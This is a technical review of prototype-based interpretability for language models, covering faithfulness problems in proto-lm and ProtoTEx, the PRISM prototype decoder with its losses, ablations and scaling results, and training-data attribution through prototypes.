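The classifier predicts "positive". An explanation that shows the closest prototype would show A, which contributes almost nothing to the decision. B contributes most.

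C hardly raises the positive score, but its negative weight lowers the other class's score, so it still accounts for more than a third of the lead. Koulogeorge and colleagues object to negative weights for this reason. With them, a classifier can choose a class mainly because the text doesn't fit the alternatives, and then no single prototype is clearly the most influential.

### The displayed text took no part in the calculation

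The criticism also concerns the labels. Proto-lm shows the reader a training text whose own vector plays no part in the prediction.

Suppose the input is at (3, 0). One prototype is at (2, 0), a distance of 1, and another is at (3, 1.5), a distance of 1.5, so the explanation ranks the prototype at (2, 0) first. But suppose the training text that labels it is at (1, 0), which is 2 away from the input, and the other prototype's training text is at the same point as its prototype, 1.5 away. The reader then sees the less similar text at the top of the list.

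Koulogeorge and colleagues call the distance between a prototype and its labeling text the faithfulness gap. They measured it for proto-lm and ProtoTEx on five-class film sentiment and on cancer abstracts, and it was above zero for every prototype. This is expected, because training can place a prototype's vector anywhere, and it will almost never land exactly on a training text. The gap matters only if it is large enough to change what a reader would conclude. Xie and colleagues had measured the same distance in their original work and found it much smaller than with ProtoPNet's training objective and about the same as in ProtoTEx. They treated it as a measure of how good the labels were, whereas Koulogeorge and colleagues treat any gap as a failure of faithfulness. Faithfulness comes in degrees, so the problem seems minor when a prototype almost coincides with its text and serious when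 it lies far from every text.

### The repair and what it costs

The repair requires non-negative class weights and ranks the prototypes in the explanation by weight times similarity for the predicted class. After training, it also projects each prototype, moving it onto its nearest training text.

Little of this was new for text. ProSeNet, which Ming and Qu helped design in 2019, already had non-negative weights and projection, but researchers who moved prototypes onto pretrained language models had dropped them.

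Koulogeorge and colleagues tested the repair on proto-lm, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient. ProtoPatient was designed to predict diagnoses from clinical notes and has one prototype per class. The team tested all three designs with BERT-base, RoBERTa-large and BART-large, and also tested proto-lm and ProtoTEx with ELECTRA and Llama-2-7B, a decoder with 7 billion parameters. The tasks were SST-2, SST-5, QNLI, RTE and the cancer abstracts.

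| Design | Average change in accuracy, in points | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | −5.5 (RoBERTa-large, SST-5) | +9.7 (BERT-base, cancer abstracts) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | −14.5 (BART-large, RTE) | +2.3 (RoBERTa-large, SST-5) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | −4.1 (BART-large, SST-5) | +4.3 (BART-large, RTE) |

They describe the reductions as minor, which is fair for proto-lm and ProtoPatient on average. But the accuracy of ProtoTEx with BERT-base fell from 66.7% to 53.0% on RTE, where guessing would get about half the answers right. The largest losses were with the older models. With Llama-2-7B, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +2.4 points for proto-lm and from −3.5 to +0.3 for ProtoTEx.

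Accuracy was also low before the repair. Without it, proto-lm with RoBERTa-large scored 62.1% on RTE in these experiments, compared with 88.6% in the original paper. Koulogeorge and colleagues trained for at most 15 rounds and Xie and colleagues for up to 40, which may explain part of the difference. It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy a well-trained proto-lm would lose with the repair.

#### Why ProtoTEx lost more

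Koulogeorge and colleagues suggest that ProtoTEx lost more because its prototypes don't belong to fixed classes. A ProtoTEx prototype that mainly supports one class can move to a text from another, while a proto-lm prototype can only move to a text of its own class.

Another cause may be that ProtoTEx's output layer receives distances, so a larger number means less resemblance. Once the weights can't be negative, a prototype adds more to a class's score the farther it is from the input, and ranking prototypes by weight times distance favors distant ones. A review can then count as positive because it is far from the negative prototypes, which is the kind of reasoning by elimination that the repair was supposed to prevent. Converting the distances to similarities first, as proto-lm does, would avoid this.

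Non-negative weights don't make the ranking reliable either if a prototype can support several classes. A prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for both classes adds 1.8 to each logit, so it may rank first yet have no effect on the probabilities. The repaired proto-lm doesn't have this problem, because Koulogeorge and colleagues set each prototype's weights to zero for every class but its own.

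#### Projection and the training texts

Projection works best with many texts. When Koulogeorge and colleagues projected many prototypes onto a small sample of the training data, accuracy usually dropped considerably, probably because many of the prototypes were matched to the same few texts. Accuracy improved when there were few prototypes and little data.

They also checked whether tying prototypes to particular texts made the classifier worse on new kinds of text. They trained it on short film-review excerpts and tested it on full reviews and on tweets. The repaired version did better than the original on both.

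ProtoPNet refits its class weights after projection, and ProSeNet continues training between projections. Koulogeorge and colleagues projected once, at the end, and describe no further training. Training the rest of the network after projection might recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Why proto-lm's own tests missed the problem

To test whether proto-lm's explanations were faithful, Xie and colleagues deleted the prototypes most similar to each text, from 1% to 50% of the total, and measured the relative drop in the model's confidence. This drop is called comprehensiveness. They also measured the drop when they kept only those prototypes, which is called sufficiency and is better when smaller. Confidence fell further as they deleted more of the most similar prototypes, and deleting the least similar ones had little effect.

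Deleting prototypes can reveal a bad ranking. In the example with prototypes A, B and C, the probability of the positive class is 83.5%. Deleting A, the closest prototype, lowers it only to 82.3%, while deleting B lowers it to 67.3%. But proto-lm's tests deleted prototypes in groups, so deleting 1% of 1,000 prototypes meant deleting ten at once. The weights also start out equal for all prototypes of a class, so closeness and influence may often have agreed. Both the grouping and this agreement would make occasional ranking errors hard to see in an average.

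Tests of this kind can't detect a problem with the labels, because they never use them. If someone replaced every label with a randomly chosen training text, the explanations would become worthless, but both scores would stay the same. The tests show that proto-lm uses its prototypes, which is only part of what a faithful explanation requires.

Koulogeorge and colleagues point out that projection would make the tests valid, since deleting the prototype would then mean deleting the displayed text. They didn't run the tests on their repaired models, so their case that the repaired explanations are faithful relies only on the design. Scores from the repaired models would have been informative even if, as they argue, scores from before the repair would be meaningless and leave nothing to compare with.

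### Can a few prototypes settle the decision?

Even a correctly ranked explanation may leave out too much. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two species of penguin.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first photo | Similarity, second photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
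| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photo scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The closest prototype in both is the royal beak, with a similarity of 8, so an explanation that shows only the closest prototype is the same for two opposite predictions. In the second photo, that prototype adds nothing to the score for emperor, the predicted class.

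Ranking by weight times similarity would fix this example by showing the emperor's neck patch for the second photo, but it would not guarantee that a short list is enough. Suppose a text classifier has 500 prototypes per class, all with a weight of 1, and displays ten positive prototypes with a similarity of 0.9. Those ten add 9 points to the positive score. If all 500 negative prototypes have a similarity of 0.02, they add 10 points to the negative score. Someone who sees only the top ten cannot tell whether the many weak similarities outweigh the ten strong ones.

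Soria and colleagues counted how many of the most similar prototypes a person would need to know to be certain of the predicted class, whatever the remaining similarities were. For ProtoPNet-style networks, the average was 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. Ten were enough on average only for handwritten digits. Misclassified birds needed 352 on average, compared with 217 for correctly classified ones. This standard is strict because it allows combinations of similarities that no real photograph would produce, so a shorter list might be adequate in practice. Still, the results show that a typical ten-prototype explanation gives only part of the evidence.

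These results come from image networks. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cosine similarity and other measures, also on image networks. But the counting procedure needs only similarity scores and class weights, so it would also work on a repaired proto-lm.

### The language model remains unexplained

The repair makes the last step of the classifier easy to follow. But as with ProtoPNet, the explanation still leaves out the network that determines which vectors are close. Both Xie and colleagues and Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When "street" replaced "saint" in the encyclopedia entry, an accurate list of prototypes and contributions could show the change but not its cause, which was inside the encoder.

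proto-lm's highlighted words fill this gap only partly. For "not a good film", proto-lm might highlight "good" in a negative review without showing how the language model had reversed its meaning.

The explained part of the classifier becomes a smaller share as the language model gets larger. For sentiment classification with Llama-2-7B, proto-lm used 400 prototypes of 4,096 numbers each, or about 1.6 million in all. The explanation doesn't cover the 7 billion parameters of the model beneath them.

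## Can a language model be trained to predict the next token through prototypes?

The classifiers above choose among a few labels once per text, whereas a decoder chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so its prototypes have to cover almost anything that people write. Ley and colleagues built PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling), a family of decoders with up to 1.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch with a layer of prototypes between the last hidden state and the language-model head. The loss in accuracy ranged from almost nothing to moderate. PRISM's arithmetic adds up exactly, but it would do so even with meaningless prototypes, so it doesn't show that the prototypes explain the predictions.

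### How PRISM computes a prediction

PRISM leaves the transformer unchanged up to the last hidden state $z_t$. It then compares this state with $K$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$. The activation of a prototype is its cosine similarity to the hidden state, with negative values set to zero:

$$a_{t,i}=\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{z_t\cdot p_i}{\lVert z_t\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}\right)$$

The layer keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If $\mathcal K_t$ is the set of prototypes that remain, their weighted sum $\hat z_t$ approximates the hidden state:

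$$\hat z_t=\sum_{i\in\mathcal K_t}p_i\,a_{t,i}$$

Whatever the sum misses is the residual, $r_t=z_t-\hat z_t$.

The language-model head $W$ is linear, so the logits split into one contribution from each active prototype and one from the residual:

$$\ell_t=W(\hat z_t+r_t)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal K_t}a_{t,i}\,(Wp_i)+Wr_t$$

The vector $Wp_i$ contains one score for every token in the vocabulary. It stays fixed after training, so the context determines only the weight given to each prototype's scores.

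*PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the system, explains that reusing the head is equivalent to using a ProtoPNet-style class matrix constrained to the form $WP$, where the columns of $P$ are the prototypes. Reusing the head avoids the enormous matrix that ProtoPNet's design would need for a full vocabulary. In small experiments, the ProtoPNet-style version also took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity.

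Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the prototypes are (4, 0), (0, 5) and (−3, 4). Their cosine similarities to the hidden state are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.28. With $k=2$, we keep only the first two. Weighted by their similarities, they add up to (2.4, 4), which leaves a residual of (0.6, 0). If the head's rows for "help" and "bit" are (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1), the logits split as follows.

| Source | Vector | Adds to "help" | Adds to "bit" |
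|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (4, 0) | (2.4, 0) | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| Prototype (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Residual | (0.6, 0) | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Logit | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 4.60 |

Ley and Adebayo require activations to be non-negative so that predictions rest on resemblance to prototypes rather than on a lack of it. But $Wp_i$ can contain negative scores, so an active prototype can still lower a token's logit. The restriction is therefore weaker than Koulogeorge and colleagues' requirement that proto-lm's class weights be non-negative.

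### "Fixed with a little ..."

Ley and colleagues illustrate the method with a model trained on TinyStories. They describe four of the 16 prototypes that PRISM activates after the words "can be fixed with a little" in one story.

| Prototype | Apparent meaning | Tokens it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | A stock phrase, "a little bit" | bit |
| 76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | Less tangible ways to repair something | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
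| 497 | Support from other people | help, love, patience |

The breakdown covers every candidate token, including those the model doesn't choose. Prototype 605 provides most of the support for "bit", and prototypes 76 and 497 both support "help". The training passages nearest to prototype 884 involve care and love, effort, and creativity, which fits the tokens this prototype supports.

A plain list of next-token probabilities would also have "bit", "help" and "love" near the top. PRISM also shows that "help" is likely for two separate reasons and "bit" for a third, and it points to earlier passages of each kind. Judging a prototype's influence requires comparing its contributions across tokens, because a prototype that added 3 points to every token's score would look influential for each token without changing any of the probabilities.

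### An exact split that any vectors would give

Since $r_t$ is defined as $z_t-\hat z_t$, adding $\hat z_t$ and $r_t$ always returns $z_t$, whatever the prototypes are. If the layer in the toy example had only the poorly matching prototype (−3, 4), it would add −0.28 to "help" and 0.95 to "bit", and the residual would add 5.28 and 3.65. The logits would still be 5.00 and 4.60. A layer of random vectors would give the same predictions and an equally exact split.

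An ordinary transformer's output can also be split exactly, without any special training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) divides the difference between two answers' logits among a model's attention heads and feed-forward steps. These contributions add up to the full difference, but tracing where the heads got their information took separate experiments.

PRISM's split is useful as an explanation only if the prototypes account for most of the prediction, leaving a small residual. The prototypes must also be well grounded, which means that the training passages that illustrate each one are closely related to it.

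Even a small residual can change the predicted word. In the table above, the residual accounts for only 1.4% of the hidden state's squared length, but without it "help" would score 4.40 and "bit" 4.48, so the prototypes alone would predict "bit" instead of "help".

The usual objective of predicting the next token can't provide either property. In these formulas, moving a prototype changes $\hat z_t$ and $r_t$ by opposite amounts, so the prediction stays the same. Training on this objective alone therefore wouldn't determine where the prototypes go.

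### The four losses

PRISM therefore minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_{\text{REC}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{REC}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{R_1}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{R_2}$$

Cross-entropy, $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$, is the standard loss for language models. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this number.

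The reconstruction loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{REC}}$, is the squared length of the residual, $\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert^2$. It pushes the active prototypes to account for as much of the hidden state as possible.

The last two are clustering losses. For a batch with $n$ token positions, they are

$$\mathcal L_{R_1}=-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_j\,\cos(p_i,z_j),\qquad \mathcal L_{R_2}=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\,\cos(p_i,z_j)$$

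$\mathcal L_{R_1}$ pulls every prototype toward the most similar hidden state in the batch. Without it, a prototype that was never the best match for any hidden state could drift away from real text. $\mathcal L_{R_2}$ pulls every hidden state and its most similar prototype together, because the prototypes could otherwise crowd around a few common contexts and leave the rest uncovered.

Li and colleagues used the same pair of terms for handwritten digits, with squared distance instead of cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues also penalized patches that were near the prototypes of other classes. PRISM has no such penalty because its prototypes don't belong to particular tokens. Ley and Adebayo describe an optional loss that spreads the prototypes apart, but the large training runs didn't use it.

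Clustering pulls the hidden states and the prototypes toward each other, which could make a language model worse. Abrahao's results suggest that the spread of hidden states around their centers contains information about the context, and clustering could remove some of that information.

### Ablations on children's stories

Ley and colleagues measured the downside using TinyStories and a backbone of 124 million parameters. Their standard version has $K=1{,}024$ prototypes and $k=16$ active ones, and each of the other rows in the table changes one setting. Grounding here is the average cosine similarity between a prototype and the nearest hidden state. The last column gives the average rank of the correct next token in the active prototypes' lists of scores, weighted by how much each prototype contributed to that token. A low rank means that the prototypes score the correct token above most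 others.

| Version | Cross-entropy | Grounding | Increase without residual | Increase without prototypes | Weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 15.4 |
| No clustering | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 0.610 | 7.921 | 61.6 |
| Mild clustering | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 0.610 | 8.085 | 12.8 |
| Strong clustering | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 0.726 | 7.970 | 11.7 |
| $k=8$ | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 5.3 |
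| $k=32$ | 1.2502 | 0.985 | 0.364 | 8.533 | 44.3 |
| $k=64$ | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 43.1 |
| $K=512$ | 1.2491 | 0.994 | 0.645 | 7.944 | 12.1 |
| $K=2{,}048$ | 1.2515 | 0.955 | 0.619 | 8.172 | 13.9 |
| $K=4{,}096$ | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 0.569 | 8.412 | 8.1 |

#### Clustering

Standard clustering raised grounding from 0.179 to 0.987, while cross-entropy rose only from 1.2435 to 1.2513, an increase of less than 1% in perplexity. Grounding is a cosine, so the angle fell from about 80 degrees, close to perpendicular, to about 9 degrees. Mild clustering already gave most of the benefit. Strong clustering added little grounding and raised perplexity by 3% over no clustering.

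A small residual doesn't guarantee grounding, meaning that the prototypes resemble real hidden states. The version without clustering had about as small a residual as the standard version, so its prototypes rebuilt the hidden states well, but they resembled hardly any real ones. In a story about a "yummy cake", its most important prototype favored "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With clustering, the top prototype favored "cake", "pastry" and "batter".

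Clustering also made the prototypes more selective, though perhaps less than one would hope. Ley and colleagues sampled pairs of tokens and checked whether each pair shared an active prototype. 93.4% of pairs did without clustering, and 73.2% did with it. If each token activated 16 of the 1,024 prototypes at random, only about 22% of pairs would share one. Some prototypes must therefore be active in a large share of contexts, which makes it hard to regard them as typical cases of anything. But tokens with similar final hidden states were 36.5% more likely than random pairs to share a prototype, so nearly all of them did.

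#### Removing the residual or the prototypes

Cross-entropy barely changed with $k$ or $K$, which is unsurprising given PRISM's design. The residual restores the full hidden state however many prototypes are active, so these settings affect the predictions only through the way the extra losses shape the backbone. The small differences show that the extra losses do little harm, but they don't establish that 16 prototypes are enough to predict the next word.

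The removal columns are more informative on that point. Removing the residual would raise the standard model's perplexity from 3.5 to 6.6, while removing the prototypes would raise it to about 11,000. Ley and colleagues conclude that the prototypes account for most of the predictive computation.

That is true in a limited sense. Subtracting any close approximation from a hidden state leaves only a small remainder, from which the head can predict very little. The poorly grounded prototypes trained without clustering passed the same test, with an increase of 7.921. So the test shows that the approximation is good, but not that its parts are recognizable cases. A perplexity of 6.6 is also well above 3.5, so even in simple stories the 16 prototypes leave out much of what the model uses.

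Part of this loss may arise because PRISM never has to predict without its residual during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model that does, Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, the company where Ley and Adebayo developed PRISM. Steerling-8B splits each hidden state into labeled concepts, unlabeled concepts and a residual, and the split is exact for the same reason as PRISM's. Training randomly switches off parts of the residual, so the model can lower its next-token loss by relying on its concepts. The share of the prediction that went through the concepts increased with model size. Steerling-8B's concepts are not prototypes, and they require a library of more than 33,000 labeled topics, whereas PRISM needs no labels. It should be possible to switch off PRISM's residual in the same way.

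#### How many prototypes?

Using fewer active prototypes makes the explanation clearer, but it then covers less of the calculation. With $k=64$, perplexity without the residual is only 4.2, but a reader has to look through 64 prototypes for a single word, most of them vague. With $k=8$, the prototypes are specific, but perplexity without the residual is 9.1. Before "dragon" in one story, for example, the top prototype favored "story", "bird" and "and" with $k=16$, and "dragon", "knight" and "king" with $k=8$.

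Using more prototypes makes each one more specific, but grounding falls to 0.823 at $K=4{,}096$. One likely reason is that $\mathcal L_{R_1}$ averages over all prototypes, so it pulls on each one less as their number grows.

### Scaling to 1.6 billion parameters

Ley and colleagues then trained PRISM on ordinary web text, alongside plain GPT-style models with the same backbone, optimizer and data. One corpus was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The other was a sample of Nemotron-CC, a large web collection, with added code and scientific text. The table compares the models after 10 billion tokens. The benchmark average covers seven tests of common sense, reading and school science, with no examples in the prompt.

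| Corpus and size | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, PRISM | Benchmark average, plain | Benchmark average, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| Nemotron-CC, 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

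The two corpora use different tokenizers, so perplexities are comparable only within a corpus. PRISM's perplexity was 10% to 14% higher than the plain model's at the three smaller sizes and 5% higher at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, where the benchmark averages were nearly equal.

The gap between prototype and plain models was smaller for the largest model, but its settings also differed, so size may not explain the change. The three smaller models had 8,192 prototypes with 256 active per token, far more than anyone could read. The largest had 16,384 with 32 active and half the weight on clustering. Ley and Adebayo had reported an earlier version with 1.6 billion parameters, and its parameter count implies 8,192 prototypes, as in the smaller models. Its cross-entropy was 2.8368, compared with 2.7242 for the plain model. They describe this as within 5%, which is correct for cross-entropy,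 but the perplexities are 17.06 and 15.24, a difference of 12%.

With the original number of prototypes, the gap was about as large at 1.6 billion parameters as at the smaller sizes. It narrowed because of a later, better PRISM run. The plain model's result is the same in both comparisons, so it may not have been rerun. We can't tell which change helped, but using fewer active prototypes evidently didn't prevent a better result.

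The Nemotron-CC results are less favorable. With equal training data, PRISM's perplexity was 15% higher than the plain model's, and its benchmark average was 2.35 points lower. PRISM did slightly better than the plain model, with a perplexity of 15.26 and an average of 49.75%, only after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many. No plain model was trained for that long. FineWeb-Edu also lacks an equally long plain run to compare with PRISM's second pass through the data, which brought its perplexity to 14.78 and its average to 49.94%.

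Perplexity is probably a better measure of how much performance PRISM loses, because the benchmarks are noisy for models this small. On WinoGrande, which offers two possible answers, every model scored between 49.9% and 53.8%, so none did much better than guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, PRISM fell from 59.4% to 53.2% between 10 and 20 billion Nemotron-CC tokens, then rose to 61.0% at 30 billion. BoolQ alone accounts for more than half of the benchmark gap at 760 million parameters.

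PRISM needs only a little more computing than a plain model. The 16,384 prototypes of the largest model add 1.7% to its parameters, though the same number would add about 10% to those of the smallest model. On one Nvidia H200 processor, PRISM trained at 40,400 tokens per second, compared with 41,500 for the plain model, and peak memory use rose from 49.1 to 50.9 gigabytes.

Grounding stayed between 0.943 and 0.997 in all of these runs, and reconstruction error stayed low. But the scaling results don't include perplexity without the residual. On the children's stories, that figure showed how much the prototypes left out, and ordinary web text is much more varied.

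### Prototypes without projection

PRISM has no projection step, so it doesn't meet ProtoPNet's requirement that every prototype be a real training case. To illustrate a prototype, Ley and Adebayo run the trained model over the training text and keep the positions where the prototype is most active. The selection stabilizes after about 1% of the data. These passages are the prototype's neighbors, but their hidden states aren't used in the prediction, so PRISM has the same kind of faithfulness gap as proto-lm.

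Ley and colleagues deliberately left out projection so that a prototype could represent a range of possible next tokens. For example, two of the passages nearest to prototype 8630 in the FineWeb-Edu model describe educational goals and break off after "a sense of", and the prototype favors "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

Their reason is only partly convincing. The hidden state after "a sense of" in a single passage already represents many possible continuations, so projecting onto it would not reduce the prototype to one word. A better argument is that each passage has its own peculiarities. For example, one of these two is about an arts program, and a prototype in the middle of the group can leave that out.

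Projecting the prototypes of a finished PRISM model would leave all its predictions exactly the same, because the residual absorbs any change to the prototypes. The residual would just be larger. In other prototype networks, projection can lower accuracy, which is the main argument against it. The projection should copy only a passage's direction and keep the prototype's length. When 16 or 32 active prototypes point roughly the same way as the hidden state, they have to be much shorter than it on average, or their sum would overshoot. This experiment would take little compute and would show how much of the calculation real training cases could account for.

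The grounding score gives some idea of how far to trust the passages. An average of 0.987 suggests that the nearest passage is usually a good match, but an average can hide badly grounded prototypes, and readers normally see several passages. High cosine similarities may also be less impressive than they look, since Ethayarajh found that even random words in GPT-2's last layer had similarities close to 1. The score would be easier to interpret alongside the average similarity for random pairs in PRISM.

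A prototype that matches the context well can still explain less of the prediction than it seems to. One of the passages for prototype 13218 ends with "until America entered World War II in", and the prototype's top tokens are 1945, 1941, 1944, 1939 and 1940. The prototype explains why a year from the war should come next, but it ranks 1945 above the correct answer, 1941, so the preference for 1941 would have to come from other prototypes or from the residual.

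Many prototypes represent something even simpler. When Ley and Adebayo sorted the prototypes of a 1.6-billion-parameter model into categories, about 35% dealt with the forms of words and 20% with grammatical structure, compared with 7% for medicine and biology and 5% for science and technology. One completes "San" with "Francisco" or "Diego", and another continues a web address after "http://". A language model needs to learn these patterns, but they explain little about why a chatbot gave a piece of medical advice.

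### The layers before the prototypes

PRISM's largest model has 48 layers, and the explanation begins after the last of them. In the story about fixing something, the explanation shows that prototype 605 raised the score of "bit". It doesn't show which earlier words activated that prototype, or how the model inferred that a broken thing might need love. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* points out that a direct breakdown of the logits attributes each part to the last component that wrote it, which may not be where the information came from. This applies to PRISM because the prototypes are always the last component.

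Ley and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM exposes only the model's final interface, and they propose adding prototypes inside the transformer. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues promise answers to specific questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, but don't claim that people can understand the entire model. They present the training passages that Steerling-8B retrieves as evidence of similarity, not influence. PRISM's passages need the same caution, because a passage can lie close to an active prototype without having caused the model to learn that prototype.

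## Can prototypes trace an output to training data and correct it?

The training passages nearest to a PRISM prototype resemble it, but that doesn't show that they influenced the model's output. Training data attribution tries to estimate which training examples made a given output more likely, for instance to settle a copyright claim or find the source of a false statement. Ley and colleagues used PRISM's prototypes for attribution, and they also changed the prototypes' contributions to correct wrong answers and suppress sexual content. These interventions clearly changed what the model wrote, but the evidence that prototypes can identify the training texts responsible for an output is much weaker.

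### From resemblance to influence

Ley and Adebayo first proposed a simple form of attribution. They store the training positions nearest to each prototype, and when a prototype is active, those positions share credit in proportion to its activation. This requires no gradients or Hessians, but it measures only similarity. If the model predicted "help" after "can be fixed with a little", a stored passage would get the same credit whether it continued with "help" or with "bit".

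An influence function instead estimates how an output would change if training had given one example slightly more or less weight. It starts from gradients. The gradient of a text's loss lists how the loss changes as each of the model's parameters increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other. The influence score is

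$$I = g_{\text{query}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

where the two $g$ vectors are the gradients for the output in question and for a training example. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. In a strongly curved direction, the rest of the training data resists any change, so one example has little effect.

Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). If we ignore curvature, their scores are 2 and 1. If the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the scores become 0.2 and 1, so the second example is more influential.

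The difficulty is the size of the gradients and the Hessian. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one training example's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*), and the Hessian has as many rows and columns as the gradient has entries. The standard approximation for language models, EK-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.

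### Why a few active prototypes are cheap to score

Ley and colleagues reduce the problem by computing influence only through the prototypes. A model with 124 million parameters and 4,096 prototypes has about 3.1 million numbers in its prototypes, and each training position affects only a few of them. For a position where the next token is $y$, the next-token part of the gradient for an active prototype $i$ is

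$$a_i\,(W^\top \pi - W_y)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation, $\pi$ contains the probabilities that the prototypes alone would give each token, and $W_y$ is the language-model head's row for $y$. Inactive prototypes have a gradient of zero. The vector in parentheses is the same for every active prototype, so each position needs only a short record of which prototypes were active, how strongly, which token came next, and a summary of the predicted probabilities. Scoring a stored position then takes a few multiplications and no new pass through the model.

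An example with a vocabulary of two tokens shows what this adds to similarity. The token "help" has the row (1, 0.5) and "bit" has the row (0.2, 1). In a training passage, two prototypes have activations of 0.6 and 0.8 and together predict "help" with 60% probability. The passage continues with "help", so the vector in parentheses is (0.68, 0.7) − (1, 0.5) = (−0.32, 0.2). If a query has exactly the same activations and probabilities, the passage's influence, ignoring curvature, is 0.14 for "help" and −0.21 for "bit". The passage made "help" more likely and "bit" less likely, although its resemblance to the query is the same in both cases.

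### What clustering does to the curvature

Inverting the Hessian is easier if it is nearly block-diagonal, meaning that each prototype has its own small block and the entries linking different prototypes are close to zero. Ley and colleagues proved that, with the sets of active prototypes held fixed, the curvature of the reconstruction and clustering losses is

$$H=\eta\,(G_A\otimes I)+B$$

The constant $\eta$ is a scale factor. The matrix $B$ comes from clustering and is exactly block-diagonal, with one block for each prototype. $G_A$ records which prototypes are active together. Its entry for two prototypes is the product of their activations, summed over all positions. The $\otimes I$ applies $G_A$ equally to every coordinate of the prototype vectors. If one position has activations (0.8, 0.6, 0) and another has (0, 0, 1), the entry of $G_A$ for the first two prototypes is 0.48, and the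 entries pairing either of them with the third are 0.

Their second theorem concerns the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest curvature to its smallest. When this ratio is high, a small error in the Hessian can cause a large error in the influence score. They proved that rescaling each prototype by the curvature it gets from clustering gives a simplified version of the Hessian a condition number of at most 1 plus the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled $G_A$. Stronger clustering lowers this upper bound.

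Measurements on children's stories agree with the theory. The busiest 5% of prototypes accounted for 94.6% of the joint activity without clustering and 65.1% with strong clustering. The condition number of the rescaled $G_A$ fell from about 62 million to 456. But 65.1% is still a large share for 5% of the prototypes, and strong clustering also gave the worst perplexity in the ablations on these stories.

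The theorem leaves out the next-token loss, which never moves PRISM's prototypes directly because the residual cancels any change to them. To get a score, Ley and colleagues hold the query's residual fixed and give each training position a next-token loss computed from the prototypes alone. This score estimates how the prototypes would respond to a kind of training they didn't receive. It also leaves out the backbone, where a training text probably has most of its effect.

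### The 470-fold speed-up

Ley and colleagues tested attribution on children's stories with a 124-million-parameter model. They used five query contexts, scored four to eight tokens in each, and summed the token scores to rank training sequences. On the same 20-gigabyte graphics processor, scoring with stored records was 470 times faster than EK-FAC. Full prototype scoring without stored records was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the gain came from storing them.

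The fast version treats the curvature as a single number per prototype. It found roughly 80% of the sequences that full prototype scoring placed in its top 5%. This shows how closely the fast version matches full scoring, but not whether either version finds the right texts. The prototype rankings also overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, and the overlap was greater when they included curvature. Five contexts are too few to say how far this would hold for other queries, let alone for a large model trained on web text.

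The speed comparison also somewhat favors PRISM, because ordinary gradients can be compressed and stored too. Ley and colleagues compared their records with random projections of EK-FAC gradients of the same size, and the projections recovered fewer of the relevant sequences. But random projection is a fairly weak competitor. Heo and colleagues use the training gradients to choose which directions to keep, and store only the sign of each coordinate plus a few scale factors. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better with 96 kilobytes per example than earlier compression methods did with 1,536.

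### Would removing the texts change the output?

The direct test of attribution is to remove the highest-ranked texts, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. Ley and colleagues did not run this test. They used EK-FAC as a reference and said explicitly that they did not treat it as the truth. They argue that retraining answers a different question, because they study which components a training text and an output share in one finished model. That is reasonable for inspecting the model, but someone deciding whether a model learned to produce a sentence from a publisher's articles needs to know whether it would have produced the sentence without them.

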